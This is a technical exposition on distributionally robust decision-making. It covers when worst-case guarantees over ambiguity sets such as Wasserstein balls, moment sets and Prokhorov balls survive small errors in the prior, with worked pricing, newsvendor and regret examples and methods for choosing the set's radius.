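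$$W_p\big((1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\hat\pi,\; \hat\pi\big)^p \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,W_p(\pi,\hat\pi)^p \;\le\; (1-\alpha)(r+s)^p,$$

and the mixture is back in the ball if

$$\alpha = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{r+s}\right)^p.$$

Lei and Mehrotra also note that if no two states are more than D apart, the p-th power of W_p is at most D to the power p − 1 times the order-1 distance. Weak convergence therefore makes s tend to zero for every finite p, and α follows, so balls of every finite order are rich on a bounded state space.

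With p = 2 and r = σ, the formula gives the corrections in the table above, because an order-2 ball around a point mass limits only the root-mean-square deviation from that point.

The correction grows with the order p. For r = 1 and s = 0.01, it is 1 per cent for order 1, 2 per cent for order 2, 9 per cent for order 10 and 63 per cent for order 100. As p tends to infinity, the correction tends to 100 per cent, which suggests that the order-infinity ball fails the test.

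The order-infinity ball fails the test because, around a point mass, it is a restriction on the support. Every transport plan then starts from the same state, and the order-infinity distance is the farthest that any probability moves, however small the amount. Mixing in the centre does not reduce that distance unless α is 1.

The Prokhorov distance lets a small share of the probability move any distance. By a theorem of Strassen that Kuhn and colleagues present, the Prokhorov distance is the smallest r for which some transport plan moves at most a probability r farther than r. A Prokhorov ball around a point mass therefore restricts only the probability of an interval. For example, a distribution is in the ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 0 if it gives the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 a probability of at least 0.9. To bring the point mass at 0.11 into this ball, we would have to replace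 90 per cent of it with the point mass at 0. After we replace half, its Prokhorov distance from the centre is still 0.11, whereas a convex distance would have fallen by at least half.

| Distance, on a bounded interval of states | Does it tend to zero under weak convergence? | Does mixing in a little of the centre always reduce it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, finite order | Yes | Yes |
| Total variation | No | Yes |
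| Prokhorov | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein, order infinity | No | No |

Ball and Kattwinkel note that their proof covers any metric that induces the weak topology and is convex in each argument. Total variation is convex, but shifting a prior by one cent can move it the maximum distance of 1, so s does not become small.

Kuhn and colleagues show that the balls of all three distances that fail the test can be described by a transport cost that is 0 up to some threshold and 1 beyond it. For total variation, the threshold is zero, so every move costs 1. If the centre is a point mass, a limit on the expected transport cost is a moment constraint whose moment function is the cost itself. For a Wasserstein distance of finite order, this function is a power of the distance, which is continuous. A threshold cost jumps from 0 to 1, so limiting its expected value restricts the probability of an event.

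### How the two corrections compare

The corrections for a moment set and an order-1 Wasserstein ball both have the form error/(room + error). In the ball, the room is the radius, which the decision maker chooses. In a moment set, the room δ depends on which expectations are attainable, and this can be hard to work out when there are several uncertain quantities.

The errors also have different units. If an outside prior lies at order-1 distance s from a member, its mean can be wrong by at most s. But near a valuation of 10, a shift of one cent changes the expected square by about 0.2. If each moment function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error in its expectation is at most Ls.

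Some violations of a moment constraint can be corrected by shifting very little probability. Suppose the required mean is 8, valuations have no upper limit, and a prior has mean 7.99. Giving a weight of one millionth to a valuation of about 10,008 restores the mean. In the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around the point mass at 8, a point mass at 6.99 needs a correction of 1 per cent. But an opponent who can restore the mean with so little probability can also put nearly all the probability at a valuation of zero, which reduces the seller's revenue guarantee to zero.

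### Why jumps in the payoff do no harm

Both proofs require only that the payoff function be bounded, so it can jump anywhere. A posted price of 6 shows why boundedness is enough. Let the ambiguity set be the order-1 ball of radius 1 around the point mass at 8. To stop sales, an opponent must move valuations below 6. Moving them to 5.99 takes a distance of 2.01 per unit of probability, so he can prevent a share 1/2.01 of the sales. He can bring this share as close to one half as he likes by stopping nearer to 6. The price therefore guarantees an expected revenue of 3.

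That figure already includes the revenue lost when valuations fall just below the price. The guarantee is the same whether or not a buyer with a valuation of exactly 6 buys. If the true prior is at distance 1.01 instead of 1, revenue can fall to 2.97, a drop of three cents.

With the order-infinity ball of radius 2 around the same point mass, the opponent can move every valuation down to 6 but none to 5.99, so the price of 6 guarantees revenue of 6. The guarantee is higher than with the previous ball because this ball excludes valuations such as 5.99, at which the seller earns nothing.

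### Payoffs without a limit

Boundedness, however, is essential, and Ball and Kattwinkel assume it throughout. Let the states be the non-negative numbers, let Π contain all priors with mean 1, and let the payoff be v(θ) = θ. The expected payoff is 1 under every prior in Π, so the guarantee is 1. But the point mass at 0 is in the closure of Π and gives a payoff of 0. The guarantee is therefore not robust, even though the payoff function is continuous.

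Richness still holds in this example. We can bring the point mass at 0 into the set by moving a probability of 1/n to the state n, for any large n. This tiny probability accounts for the whole expected payoff. If the payoff is min(θ, 1000) instead, the guarantee over the same set is 0, because the opponent can put the probability at states far above 1,000. The same is true of any other cap, so the guarantee of 1 comes entirely from rare states with arbitrarily large payoffs.

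If a payoff has no lower limit, no ambiguity set can make a finite guarantee robust. For any prior in the set with a finite expected payoff, we can move a share 1/n of its probability to a state where the payoff is below −n². As n grows, the resulting priors converge to the original prior, even in total variation, but their expected payoffs fall without limit.

A small probability of very large demand can greatly increase the newsvendor's expected cost. Scarf's order of 122.5 units keeps the expected cost at or below 60 whenever demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 30. If a demand of one million has probability 0.001, the expected cost rises by about 4,000, because each unit of unmet demand costs 4.

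Whether this matters depends on what the shop wants to protect. Its actual profit is 5 min(θ, q) − q, since it cannot sell more than it ordered. For an order of 122.5, this profit is continuous in demand and always between −122.5 and 490. The profit guarantee of 340 is therefore robust, but the cost guarantee of 60 from the same order is not. If demand has a known upper limit, the cost is also bounded and both guarantees are robust.

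Another solution is to consider only errors that are small in Wasserstein distance. The point mass at 0 is at distance 1 from every prior with mean 1, so it no longer counts as close to the set. An error of s then raises the newsvendor's expected cost by at most 4s. However, the shop must then be able to rule out small probabilities of enormous demands.

### Adding a support restriction

Adding a support restriction can make a moment set fail, as it did for the seller who knows that the mean valuation is 8 and that no valuation is below 4. A price of 4 guarantees her revenue of 4, but small errors can cost her almost all of it. Her set contains a prior with probability 0.99 at 4 and 0.01 at 404. If the lower atom moves to 3.99 and the upper one to 404.99, the mean is still 8, but she earns only 0.04.

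The proof for moment sets doesn't work here because mixing keeps most of the outside prior. A small α can correct the mean, but a support restriction requires all the probability below 4 to move. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the combination fails the test whenever the state space is connected (has no gaps), the restriction excludes some states, and Y contains an expectation that is not on the edge of the set of expectations attainable on the support.

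The restriction is harmless if perturbations cannot leave the support. For example, a share of customers must lie between 0 and 1, so the state space is [0, 1].

We can also write the support restriction as a moment constraint, by requiring the expectation of max(4 − θ, 0), the average shortfall below 4, to be at most 0. This function is continuous, but its expectation cannot be negative, so the constraint fails for the same reason as the one on (θ − 10)². If we allow an average shortfall of up to five cents, the expectation can be strictly below its bound, and the constraint together with the mean of 8 gives a set that passes. A price of 4 then guarantees no revenue, because nearly all valuations may lie just below 4, but a price of 3 guarantees 2.85.

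## How can a fragile guarantee be repaired?

A seller who knows that the median valuation is 10 can guarantee herself an expected revenue of 5 by charging 10, but she may sell nothing if the median is really 9.99. Charging a little less than 10 helps, but her ambiguity set doesn't determine how much less.

### Enlarging the ambiguity set

Ball and Kattwinkel propose the following procedure. The seller first solves her problem over the original set Π. If Π is globally robust, or if the guarantee she finds turns out to be robust, she stops there. Otherwise she picks a radius r > 0, replaces Π with its Wasserstein neighbourhood

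$$\Pi_r = \{\pi : W(\pi, \Pi) \le r\},$$

and solves the problem again. Wasserstein neighbourhoods are rich, so with bounded payoffs the new decision's guarantee over Π_r is robust.

For the median seller, let r be 0.05, so that the true prior can differ from one with median 10 by an average of five cents. Suppose she charges a fixed price p below 10. The opponent starts with half the probability at 0 and half at 10, and moves valuations from 10 to just below p. Each unit of probability travels 10 − p, so he can stop a further 0.05/(10 − p) of the sales. Her guarantee is

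$$p\left(\frac12 - \frac{0.05}{10-p}\right),$$

which is highest at p = 9, where it equals 4.05.

The seller does better by drawing the price at random from the interval between a = 8.62 and 10, with a density proportional to 1/p. A buyer with valuation θ in this interval then pays 6.73 × (θ − 8.62) on average, which falls steadily, without jumps, as θ falls. If the median is 10, the seller earns at least 4.65. An average error of five cents reduces this by at most 6.73 × 0.05 = 0.34, so she still earns at least 4.31.

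No selling rule guarantees more than 4.31 over this neighbourhood, because it contains a prior under which no price earns more than that. Under this prior, which is at distance 0.05 from the original set, the valuation is 0 with probability one half and, for every x from 8.62 to 10, at least x with probability 4.31/x.

| Pricing rule | Guarantee if the median is 10 | Guarantee over the neighbourhood of radius 0.05 |
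|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 10 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 9 | 4.50 | 4.05 |
| Random price from 8.62 to 10 | 4.65 | 4.31 |

The repair therefore costs her 0.35 if her original set was right. If the valuations of 10 were really 9.99, she would earn 4.61 instead of nothing.

In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Ball and Kattwinkel state that any ambiguity set can be "slightly enriched" so that every guarantee over it is robust. An enlargement of any positive radius is enough, but even a very small one can have a large effect on a particular decision. For example, the guarantee of a fixed price of 10 drops from 5 to 0 at every positive radius.

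### How the guarantee changes with the radius

The seller now has to choose a radius, and she may fear that this is just another boundary she cannot place exactly. But a small error in the radius does little harm. Write G(r) for the guarantee of a fixed decision over Π_r, and V for its largest absolute payoff. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that for any two radii s < r,

$$0 \;\le\; G(s) - G(r) \;\le\; \frac{2V}{r}\,(r - s).$$

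The left inequality holds because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. For the right inequality, take a prior π in Π_r whose expected payoff is almost as low as G(r), and a prior π₀ in Π at distance r or less from π. (If no member of Π is quite that close, we can take one at a distance as near to r as we like.) Now mix the two, giving weight s/r to π and the rest to π₀. Since the Wasserstein distance is convex, the mixture is at most (s/r) × r = s away from π₀, so it belongs to Π_s. Therefore

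$$G(s) \;\le\; \frac{s}{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v] + \Big(1-\frac{s}{r}\Big)\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[v] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[v] + \Big(1 - \frac{s}{r}\Big)\,2V.$$

The last step holds because two expected payoffs can differ by at most 2V. Letting the expected payoff under π approach G(r) gives the result. The bound is the same for all decisions with payoffs in the same range, so the best attainable guarantee is also continuous in the radius.

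Because revenue is never negative, V can replace 2V in the bound. Even then, the bound is often loose. At a price of 9, raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the median seller's guarantee by 0.09, while the bound allows a drop of 1.50.

The bound on the slope must weaken as r approaches 0. A price of 9.99 guarantees 9.99 × (½ − 100r), which falls from almost 5 at r = 0 to nothing when r reaches half a cent. The slope is 999 in magnitude, compared with a bound of 1,998 at that radius. At a price of 10, the guarantee jumps at r = 0, which is the fragility the procedure is meant to remove.

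If Π is convex, G is also a convex function of the radius, so the guarantee falls fastest per unit of radius when the radius first increases from zero. The median seller's best fixed price is 10 − √(20r), which guarantees her 5 − √(20r) + r. A radius of 0.0005 already lowers her guarantee by 10 cents, and a radius a hundred times larger lowers it by 95 cents.

### Why not just discard the fragile decisions?

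If the median seller keeps the original set and looks for the price with the highest robust guarantee, she will find that no such price exists. A price of 9.99 has a robust guarantee of 4.995, but 9.999 has a higher one. The guarantee keeps rising as the price approaches 10, which is the one price she wants to avoid.

Ball and Kattwinkel point out two other problems. There may be no decision with a robust guarantee, and if there is one, the search may select a decision that is worse than an available alternative in every state. For example, suppose the ambiguity set contains only the point mass at 10. Decision A always pays 1. Decision B pays 3 if the valuation is at least 10 and 2 otherwise. B's guarantee of 3 is not robust, since the payoff drops to 2 at 9.99, so the search selects A, even though B always pays more. Over a neighbourhood of the point mass, B guarantees 2 and A guarantees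 1, so B is selected.

Enlarging the ambiguity set does not remove every badly chosen decision, though. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a maxmin-optimal mechanism may be *weakly dominated*, meaning that another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Suppose one decision always yields 1, and another yields 1 up to a valuation of 10 and 2 above it. Both guarantee 1 over the set of all priors, and that set cannot be enlarged. The paper's refinement replaces the single worst prior with a ranked list of priors, in which later ones break ties left by earlier ones, and restricts the list to rule out dominated mechanisms.

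### A penalty instead of a boundary

The neighbourhood treats a prior at distance r as fully possible and one slightly farther away as impossible. For a convex set Π, there is an equivalent way to describe the repaired decision that has no such boundary. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if a decision is maxmin-optimal over Π_r, then for some λ ≥ 0 it also maximises

$$\inf_{\pi}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] + \lambda\, W(\pi,\Pi)\big\},$$

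where the infimum is over all priors. The opponent can now choose any prior, but the penalty makes distant ones unattractive to him.

This is the usual Lagrange multiplier argument. Because Π is convex, the lowest expected payoff at each distance from Π forms a convex curve. Some line of slope −λ touches this curve at r and stays below it elsewhere, so the repaired decision scores G(r) + λr in the penalised problem. No other decision can score more, because its guarantee over Π_r is at most G(r) and the penalty on priors in Π_r is at most λr.

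A decision that scores k in this problem has an expected payoff of at least k − λW(π, Π) at every prior π. For the median seller's random price, λ is 6.73 and k is 4.65. Her expected payoff is therefore at least 4.65 if her original set is right, and this guarantee falls by at most 6.73 cents for each cent of distance between the true prior and that set. A fixed price of 10 scores 0 however large λ is, because the opponent can stop all sales by choosing a prior very close to the set.

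This is a special case of *variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini axiomatised in 2006. In general, the decision maker adds a penalty c(π) to the expected payoff, where c can be any suitable convex function of the prior. Maxmin preferences are the case where c is 0 on the ambiguity set and infinite outside it.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci also use a penalty to protect against errors in a set of models, but theirs is a statistical divergence from the set, such as relative entropy. Ball and Kattwinkel object that such a penalty cannot reflect that point masses on neighbouring states are close. In the median seller example, if half the probability is at 0 and half at 9.99, the relative entropy from the set of priors with median 10 is ln 2, or about 0.69. Moving the upper atom to 9.9999 or to 5 does not change this value, because it depends only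 on the share of probability below 10.

As a result, a relative-entropy penalty leaves her at the fragile price. For any price p up to 10, the opponent can reduce sales with the smallest penalty by lowering the probability of a valuation of at least p from one half to some smaller number q. The penalty depends on q but not on p, so the highest price scores best. With a penalty of 10 times the relative entropy, a price of 10 scores 3.80 and a price of 9 scores 3.52. Other weights give different scores but the same ranking.

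### A seller who minimises regret

*Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) studies a seller who knows only the range of possible valuations, for example 1/2 to 1. She minimises her worst-case expected regret, where regret is the buyer's valuation minus what he pays.

The seller's best rule is to charge 1/2 with probability 1 + ln ½ ≈ 0.307, and otherwise to draw a price between 1/2 and 1 with density 1/p. At a valuation of 1/2, regret is ½ − ½ × 0.307 ≈ 0.347. If the valuation rises slightly, the most she could have charged rises by the same amount, but so does her expected revenue, because the buyer now accepts slightly higher prices. Regret is therefore about 0.347 at every valuation from 1/2 to 1.

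If the buyer's value is just below 1/2, however, the buyer refuses every price the seller might charge, and regret jumps to almost 0.5. Moving the lower limit of the range down to 0.45 does not help. The best rule would then charge exactly 0.45 with probability 0.20, and regret would jump from 0.359 to almost 0.45 just below that limit.

Ball and Kattwinkel apply their procedure to this seller. The repaired rule keeps the density 1/p above 1/2 but spreads the atom over prices from κ to 1/2, with density α/p. Regret then rises at the finite rate α − 1 as the valuation falls below 1/2, until it reaches κ, the lowest price. The numbers κ and α depend on the radius:

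| Radius | Lowest price κ | α | Regret for valuations from 1/2 to 1 | Regret bound over the neighbourhood | Bound for the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original rule) | 0.500 | – | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.001 | 0.469 | 4.75 | 0.351 | 0.355 | 0.501 |
| 0.003 | 0.446 | 2.70 | 0.355 | 0.360 | 0.503 |
| 0.0053 | 0.429 | 2 | 0.358 | 0.363 | 0.505 |
| 0.02 | 0.429 | 2 | 0.358 | 0.378 | 0.520 |

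With a radius of 0.001, the seller accepts about half a cent more regret when valuations are in the expected range. In return, regret at a valuation of 0.499 falls from 0.499 to 0.355.

Up to a radius of about 0.0053, the buyer's valuation under the worst prior is at least x with probability κ/x, for every x from κ to 1. Every price between κ and 1 then earns κ on average, and no other price earns more. The average valuation is κ + κ ln(1/κ), so no pricing rule can bring regret below κ ln(1/κ), which is the bound in the table. At radius 0.001, for example, κ is 0.469 and the bound is 0.355.

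The opponent can also increase regret by raising valuations above 1. The seller never charges more than 1, so each cent added to such a valuation adds a cent to regret. While α is above 2, each cent by which the opponent lowers valuations from 1/2 adds more than a cent to regret, and the seller gains by spreading her low prices more widely. At α = 2, both moves add a cent of regret per cent of change. Spreading the prices further would not stop the opponent from raising valuations, so the pricing rule stops changing. Beyond the radius at which α reaches 2, the regret bound increases one for one with r.

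If valuations can be 1/e ≈ 0.368 or lower, the original rule needs no repair. Bergemann and Schlag's seller draws her price from between 1/e and 1 with density 1/p, so no single price has positive probability. She can turn away buyers with valuations below 1/e because her regret from each is at most his valuation. Ball and Kattwinkel find that this rule stays optimal at every radius r, with a regret bound of 1/e + r.

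When valuations are unbounded, regret is unbounded too, like the newsvendor's cost. The repaired bounds are therefore robust to small errors in Wasserstein distance, but they are robust in the weak topology only if valuations are capped.

### Cutting prices instead

Solving a new problem over an enlarged set can be hard, especially with several goods. A seller can instead lower the prices that were best for her original model. Hart and Nisan (2024), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, show that discounting every price by the same percentage is enough. In their simplest example, a seller charges 1.00 to a buyer whose valuation is 1.01 but may change by up to two cents. Charging 0.98 instead limits her loss to two cents.

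The general proof compares two choices from the same menu. Let x be a buyer's valuations in the original model and y his true valuations. At the original prices, a buyer with valuations x chooses an item with price t. After a discount of η, a buyer with valuations y chooses an item whose original price was t′. Write q and q′ for the probabilities with which the two items deliver each good. Neither buyer prefers the other's item, so

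$$q\cdot x - t \;\ge\; q'\cdot x - t', \qquad q'\cdot y - (1-\eta)t' \;\ge\; q\cdot y - (1-\eta)t.$$

Adding these inequalities gives (q − q′)·(x − y) ≥ η(t − t′). The left side is at most |x − y|, the sum of the changes in the valuations, so

$$t' \;\ge\; t - \frac{|x-y|}{\eta}.$$

A small change in valuations can thus push the buyer only to an item that is slightly cheaper. Averaging over the cheapest transport plan shows that if the original prices earn R under one prior, the discounted prices earn at least

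$$(1-\eta)\left(R - \frac{\delta}{\eta}\right)$$

under every prior within Wasserstein distance δ of it. The best discount is η = √(δ/R), and revenue is then at least (√R − √δ)², provided that δ is less than R.

The median seller earns at least 5 under every prior in her set, so we can apply the formula to the whole set with R = 5. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives a discount of 10 per cent and a guarantee of 4.05. The discounted price is 9, which we found earlier to be the best fixed price over the enlarged set. Discounting too little or too much lowers the guarantee. At this distance, a 1 per cent discount guarantees nothing, and a 30 per cent discount guarantees only 3.38.

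If the original prices were optimal for a single prior, the discounted prices are nearly optimal for every prior close to it. Hart and Nisan show that for any ε below 2R, a discount of ε/(2R) keeps revenue within 2ε of the best attainable under every prior at distance up to ε²/(4R). If R is 5 and ε is 0.10, a 1 per cent discount keeps the seller within 20 cents of the optimum, but only up to a distance of 0.0005. If the seller accepts a loss ten times as large, the guarantee holds up to a hundred times that distance.

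The best attainable revenue can actually fall by the square root of the distance between two priors, so this square-root relationship is not a weakness of the proof. Suppose the valuation is certain to be 1 under one prior, while under another it is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The distance between the priors is only 0.01, but the best attainable revenue falls by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9.

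The discount has to be a percentage of the price. Suppose a seller offers a basic version for $4 and a premium version for $9, and believes that a buyer values them at $6 and $11. By her estimate, the buyer gains $2 from either, and she assumes that he will choose the premium version. If the premium version is worth only $10.99 to him, he buys the basic one. Taking a dollar off both prices does not change his choice. With 10 per cent off, the prices are $3.60 and $8.10, so he gains $2.40 from the basic version and $2.89 from the premium one. He now buys the premium version, because the percentage discount saves him more on the more expensive item.

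The earlier paper *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010) uses the same incentive. Its seller knowingly works with a simplified list of buyer types. She finds the best menu for that list, then lowers each price by a fixed fraction of the item's profit. If an item costs 6 to supply and its price is 10, giving up a tenth of the profit lowers the price to 9.60. When the goods cost nothing to supply, profit equals price, so the rule is a uniform discount.

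The 2017 version of Madarász and Prat's *Sellers with misspecified models* shows that without profit sharing, even a slight error about preferences can cause a large loss that does not vanish as the error shrinks. This can happen when the buyer is almost willing to switch to an offer meant for a very different type. With profit sharing, the loss is bounded and tends to zero as the model approaches the truth. The paper also shows that two-step schemes without this kind of sharing rule do not give a valid approximation.

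A discount is easy to calculate, but it can give a weaker guarantee than the rule that is optimal over the enlarged set. For the median seller at radius 0.05, the random price guarantees 4.31 and the discounted price 4.05. For the regret-minimising seller at radius 0.001, the best uniform discount on the original rule is about 2.2 per cent, which limits regret to 0.373, compared with 0.355 under the repaired rule. The discount lowers all her prices, including high ones that did not need to change, while the repaired rule changes only the atom at 1/2.

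Discounting also works only when there are prices to cut. The prosecutor who designs a test for a judge sets no prices, and neither does the headquarters that approves or rejects a division's projects. Both can still enlarge their ambiguity sets, but the prosecutor's neighbourhood would then include priors under which the judge's average belief is 0.39, although private information cannot move that average from 0.40. She would weaken her guarantee to guard against priors that cannot occur. She could restrict the neighbourhood to priors with mean 0.40, but she would then have to check the resulting set separately, because intersecting two rich sets can create a new edge.

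## How large should the ambiguity set be?

A decision maker may want a larger ambiguity set to allow for sampling error and for changes in the distribution. A shop with 100 days of sales has only a sample from the distribution that produced them, and next year's demand may follow a different one. More data reduce the sampling error, but the shop cannot learn from old sales how far demand will move.

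The radius of a Wasserstein ball can be the sum of two allowances, one for sampling error and one for change in the distribution. If the sales record is within distance r of last year's distribution, and the distribution then moves by at most s, the new distribution is within r + s of the record. As the record grows, r can shrink towards zero, but s stays the same.

### Sampling error in a few moments

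Suppose a shop's demand is independent from day to day, with a known standard deviation of 30. The average of N days has a standard error of 30/√N, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean extends about 5.9 units on either side of the recorded average after 100 days and 2.9 after 400. In Delage and Ye's set, this corresponds to γ₁ = 3.84/N.

Scarf's profit guarantee for the shop is 4μ − 60, so the lowest mean in the range determines it. The guarantee is about 316 after 100 days and 328 after 400, and it approaches 340 as the record grows.

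For any fixed number of moments, the error in each estimate shrinks like N^(−1/2). With ten products, this applies to all 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. Halving the size of the confidence region therefore takes about four times as much data.

### A ball that contains the true prior

The simplest way to size a Wasserstein ball is to make it large enough to contain the true prior with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, with the same probability, the worst-case expected cost is then an upper bound on the true expected cost for every decision at once, so the bound holds even for a decision that the shop chose after looking at the data.

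A 2015 theorem by Fournier and Guillin gives a sufficient radius for a Wasserstein ball when the prior has light enough tails. With N samples of a single quantity and the order-1 distance, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2), as a moment region does. In dimension d above 2 it shrinks only like N^(−1/d), and no better rate is possible in general. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data.

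The reason is that observations leave most of a high-dimensional space empty. Take ten independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two states be the largest difference in any one quantity. The states within t of an observation fill a cube with sides of 2t, so at most a share N(2t)¹⁰ of the true probability lies within t of any observation. To turn the true prior into the record, a transport plan must move all the rest farther than t. Adding this up over all t gives

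$$W(\pi, \hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{10}{11} \cdot \frac12 N^{-1/10}.$$

With 1,000 observations, the distance is at least 0.23. Moving all of the true prior's mass to the centre of the cube would shift it by only 0.45 on average, so a ball of radius 0.23 allows half of that movement. Lowering the bound to 0.11 takes about a million observations.

### Why the ball need not contain the truth

A ball that contains the true distribution protects the decision maker in every problem with the same uncertain quantities, which is more protection than most decision makers need. For example, suppose an investor divides her money among ten assets whose monthly returns are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. As before, the worst-case expected loss of a portfolio x over an order-1 ball of radius r is its average loss on the recorded returns plus r times the Euclidean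 norm of x.

The true expected loss differs from the recorded average only because of errors in the ten mean returns. If e is the vector of these errors, the difference is at most |e| times the length of x. The guarantee therefore holds for every portfolio if r is at least |e|. With 95 per cent probability, |e| is at most 5√(18.3/N). The table compares this radius with a lower bound on the radius needed to contain the true prior, calculated as for the cube.

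| Monthly observations | Radius that protects every portfolio (points) | Radius needed to contain the true prior (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | at least 6.5 |
| 400 | 1.1 | at least 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | at least 4.1 |

The ball with the smaller radius excludes the true prior, but it contains a copy of the record in which every observation has moved by e. This copy has the true mean returns, which are the only feature of the prior that affects the investor's expected loss. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy generalised this idea with the *Wasserstein profile function*, the smallest distance from the record to any prior that agrees with the truth on the quantity of interest. The analyst sets the radius at a high quantile of this distance. Kuhn and colleagues report that the resulting confidence bounds tighten at the rate N^(−1/2).

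Gao reached the same rate in another way. Gao first bounded the true expected cost of one fixed decision by its recorded average plus a term that measures how much the cost varies with the state. Gao then extended the bound to all available decisions, which loosens it by an amount that depends on how varied their cost functions are, and finally approximated it by the worst case over a Wasserstein ball.

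φ-divergence balls take the idea to its extreme. A ball of this kind around a sales record cannot serve as a confidence region for a continuous prior. Yet Lam proved that, with a suitable divergence and a radius proportional to 1/N, the ball gives an asymptotically exact confidence interval for the best attainable expected cost.

N^(−1/2) is also the rate at which robustness starts to matter statistically. Blanchet and Shapiro found that the radius has a negligible effect relative to sampling noise if it shrinks faster than this, and that its effect dominates the noise if it shrinks more slowly. At exactly this rate, the effect and the noise are of similar size, and the robust correction acts like a regulariser.

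A radius chosen for one problem may be too small for another. When one set must serve several problems, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore still aim for the set to contain the true prior, but look for a less conservative shape. They divide the states into regions and limit the transport out of each region separately, so that the total allowed transport cannot all be used in one region. They choose the limits numerically so that the set contains the true prior in a prescribed share of cases. They leave a finite-sample theorem for these sets to later work.

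### Using independence

A shop that plans for ten days of independent demand, all drawn from the same distribution, only needs a ball around the empirical distribution of daily demand. Every past day counts as an observation, and because this distribution has one dimension rather than ten, the radius of an order-1 ball again shrinks like N^(−1/2).

To exploit this, the ambiguity set must keep the days independent, as in the work of Kharitenko and colleagues. In the variance example, a standard ball around the joint distribution doubled the worst case. In another of their examples, the gap between the worst cases with and without independence has no limit. The record puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1, and the cost is minus the product of two days' values. If the days are independent, the expected cost is minus the square of the mean, so it is never above 0, whatever the radius.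 The standard order-2 ball that covers all these independent pairs also contains distributions in which the two days move in opposite directions. If each day's prior may be at distance r from the record, the worst case over the standard ball is at least r².

Their convex approximations remove this gap by adding imaginary days. The opponent must choose a joint distribution for M days that does not change when the days are reordered, although the cost still depends on only two of them. This limits the opponent because many days, unlike two, cannot all be exact opposites of one another. In the example, the worst case is at most (r + 1)²/(M − 1). For r = 1, this bound is 4 with two days, 1 with five and 0.1 with 41.

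### What unlimited data cannot do for a moment set

After enough days the shop knows the mean and standard deviation of demand almost exactly, but its moment set still contains every distribution with those two values. If demand is normal, the best order earns an expected profit of 358, while Scarf's guarantee is only 340. A small order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r around the normal distribution guarantees an expected profit of 358 − 5r, because each unit by which demand falls below the order costs the shop 5 in revenue. This guarantee approaches 358 as r shrinks to zero.

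When demand is normal, Scarf's order does almost as well as the best order, so the missing 18 is mostly a loss in what the shop can guarantee. For other distributions, the order itself can also remain suboptimal, no matter how much demand data the shop has.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, repair this by mixing the record with the moment set. They minimise

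$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h] + \theta \sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi[h],$$

where θ is between 0 and 1. If the record looks normal and θ is 0.1, Scarf's order scores 0.9 × 42.2 + 0.1 × 60 ≈ 44. As the record grows and θ shrinks, the minimum cost and the best decisions converge to the true ones, even if Π is a moment set.

The weight θ can also correct a bias. A decision that minimises the average cost in the record partly fits the record's noise, so the minimum is too low on average. The worst-case figure is usually too high. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that, under mild assumptions, some intermediate θ makes the estimate right on average. This θ does not provide a guarantee, because the estimate can still be too low for the shop's particular sample.

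### Cross-validation and the price of lower sensitivity

Instead of using a confidence level, the shop can choose a radius by *cross-validation*. It sets aside part of its record, uses the rest to find the best order for each of several radii, and calculates what these orders would have cost on the days it set aside. It repeats this with other parts of the record and keeps the radius with the lowest average cost. If it sets days aside at random, they reflect the same conditions as the others, so the method addresses sampling error but not a change in those conditions.

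Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) criticise both approaches in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*. A confidence level such as 95 per cent is unrelated to the decision, and they give examples where the usual levels perform poorly on new data. Cross-validation takes the decision into account but measures only average cost, so it may choose a radius close to zero and leave the shop badly exposed to errors in the prior.

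They propose measuring this exposure directly. Let V(ε) be the worst-case expected cost of a fixed decision over a set of size ε around π̂. Its *worst-case sensitivity* is

$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \frac{V(\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h]}{g(\varepsilon)},$$

where g(ε) is the rate at which the worst case grows, usually ε itself. For small sets, minimising the worst case is almost the same as minimising the expected cost plus g(ε) × S. Solving the robust problem for a range of sizes therefore traces out the trade-off between the two, and the decision maker can stop where a further reduction in sensitivity costs too much.

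The exposure that S measures depends on the kind of set. For smooth φ-divergences, S is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost, and for total variation it is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest cost. For the order-1 Wasserstein distance, S is the steepest rise in cost per unit of distance from any observation. In the newsvendor problem this rise is 4 for every sensible order quantity, so choosing a different one does not reduce S. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that the order-1 ball may be a poor choice for inventory problems.

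With the order-2 distance, the sensitivity is the root-mean-square slope of the cost, which the shop can reduce by making shortages rarer. Its trade-off for a normal reference prior looks like this:

| Order-2 radius | Best order | Expected cost under the reference prior | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125.2 | 42.0 | 2.00 |
| 6.3 | 130 | 42.5 | 1.84 |
| 19.7 | 140 | 46.4 | 1.54 |
| 33 | 150 | 53.0 | 1.31 |

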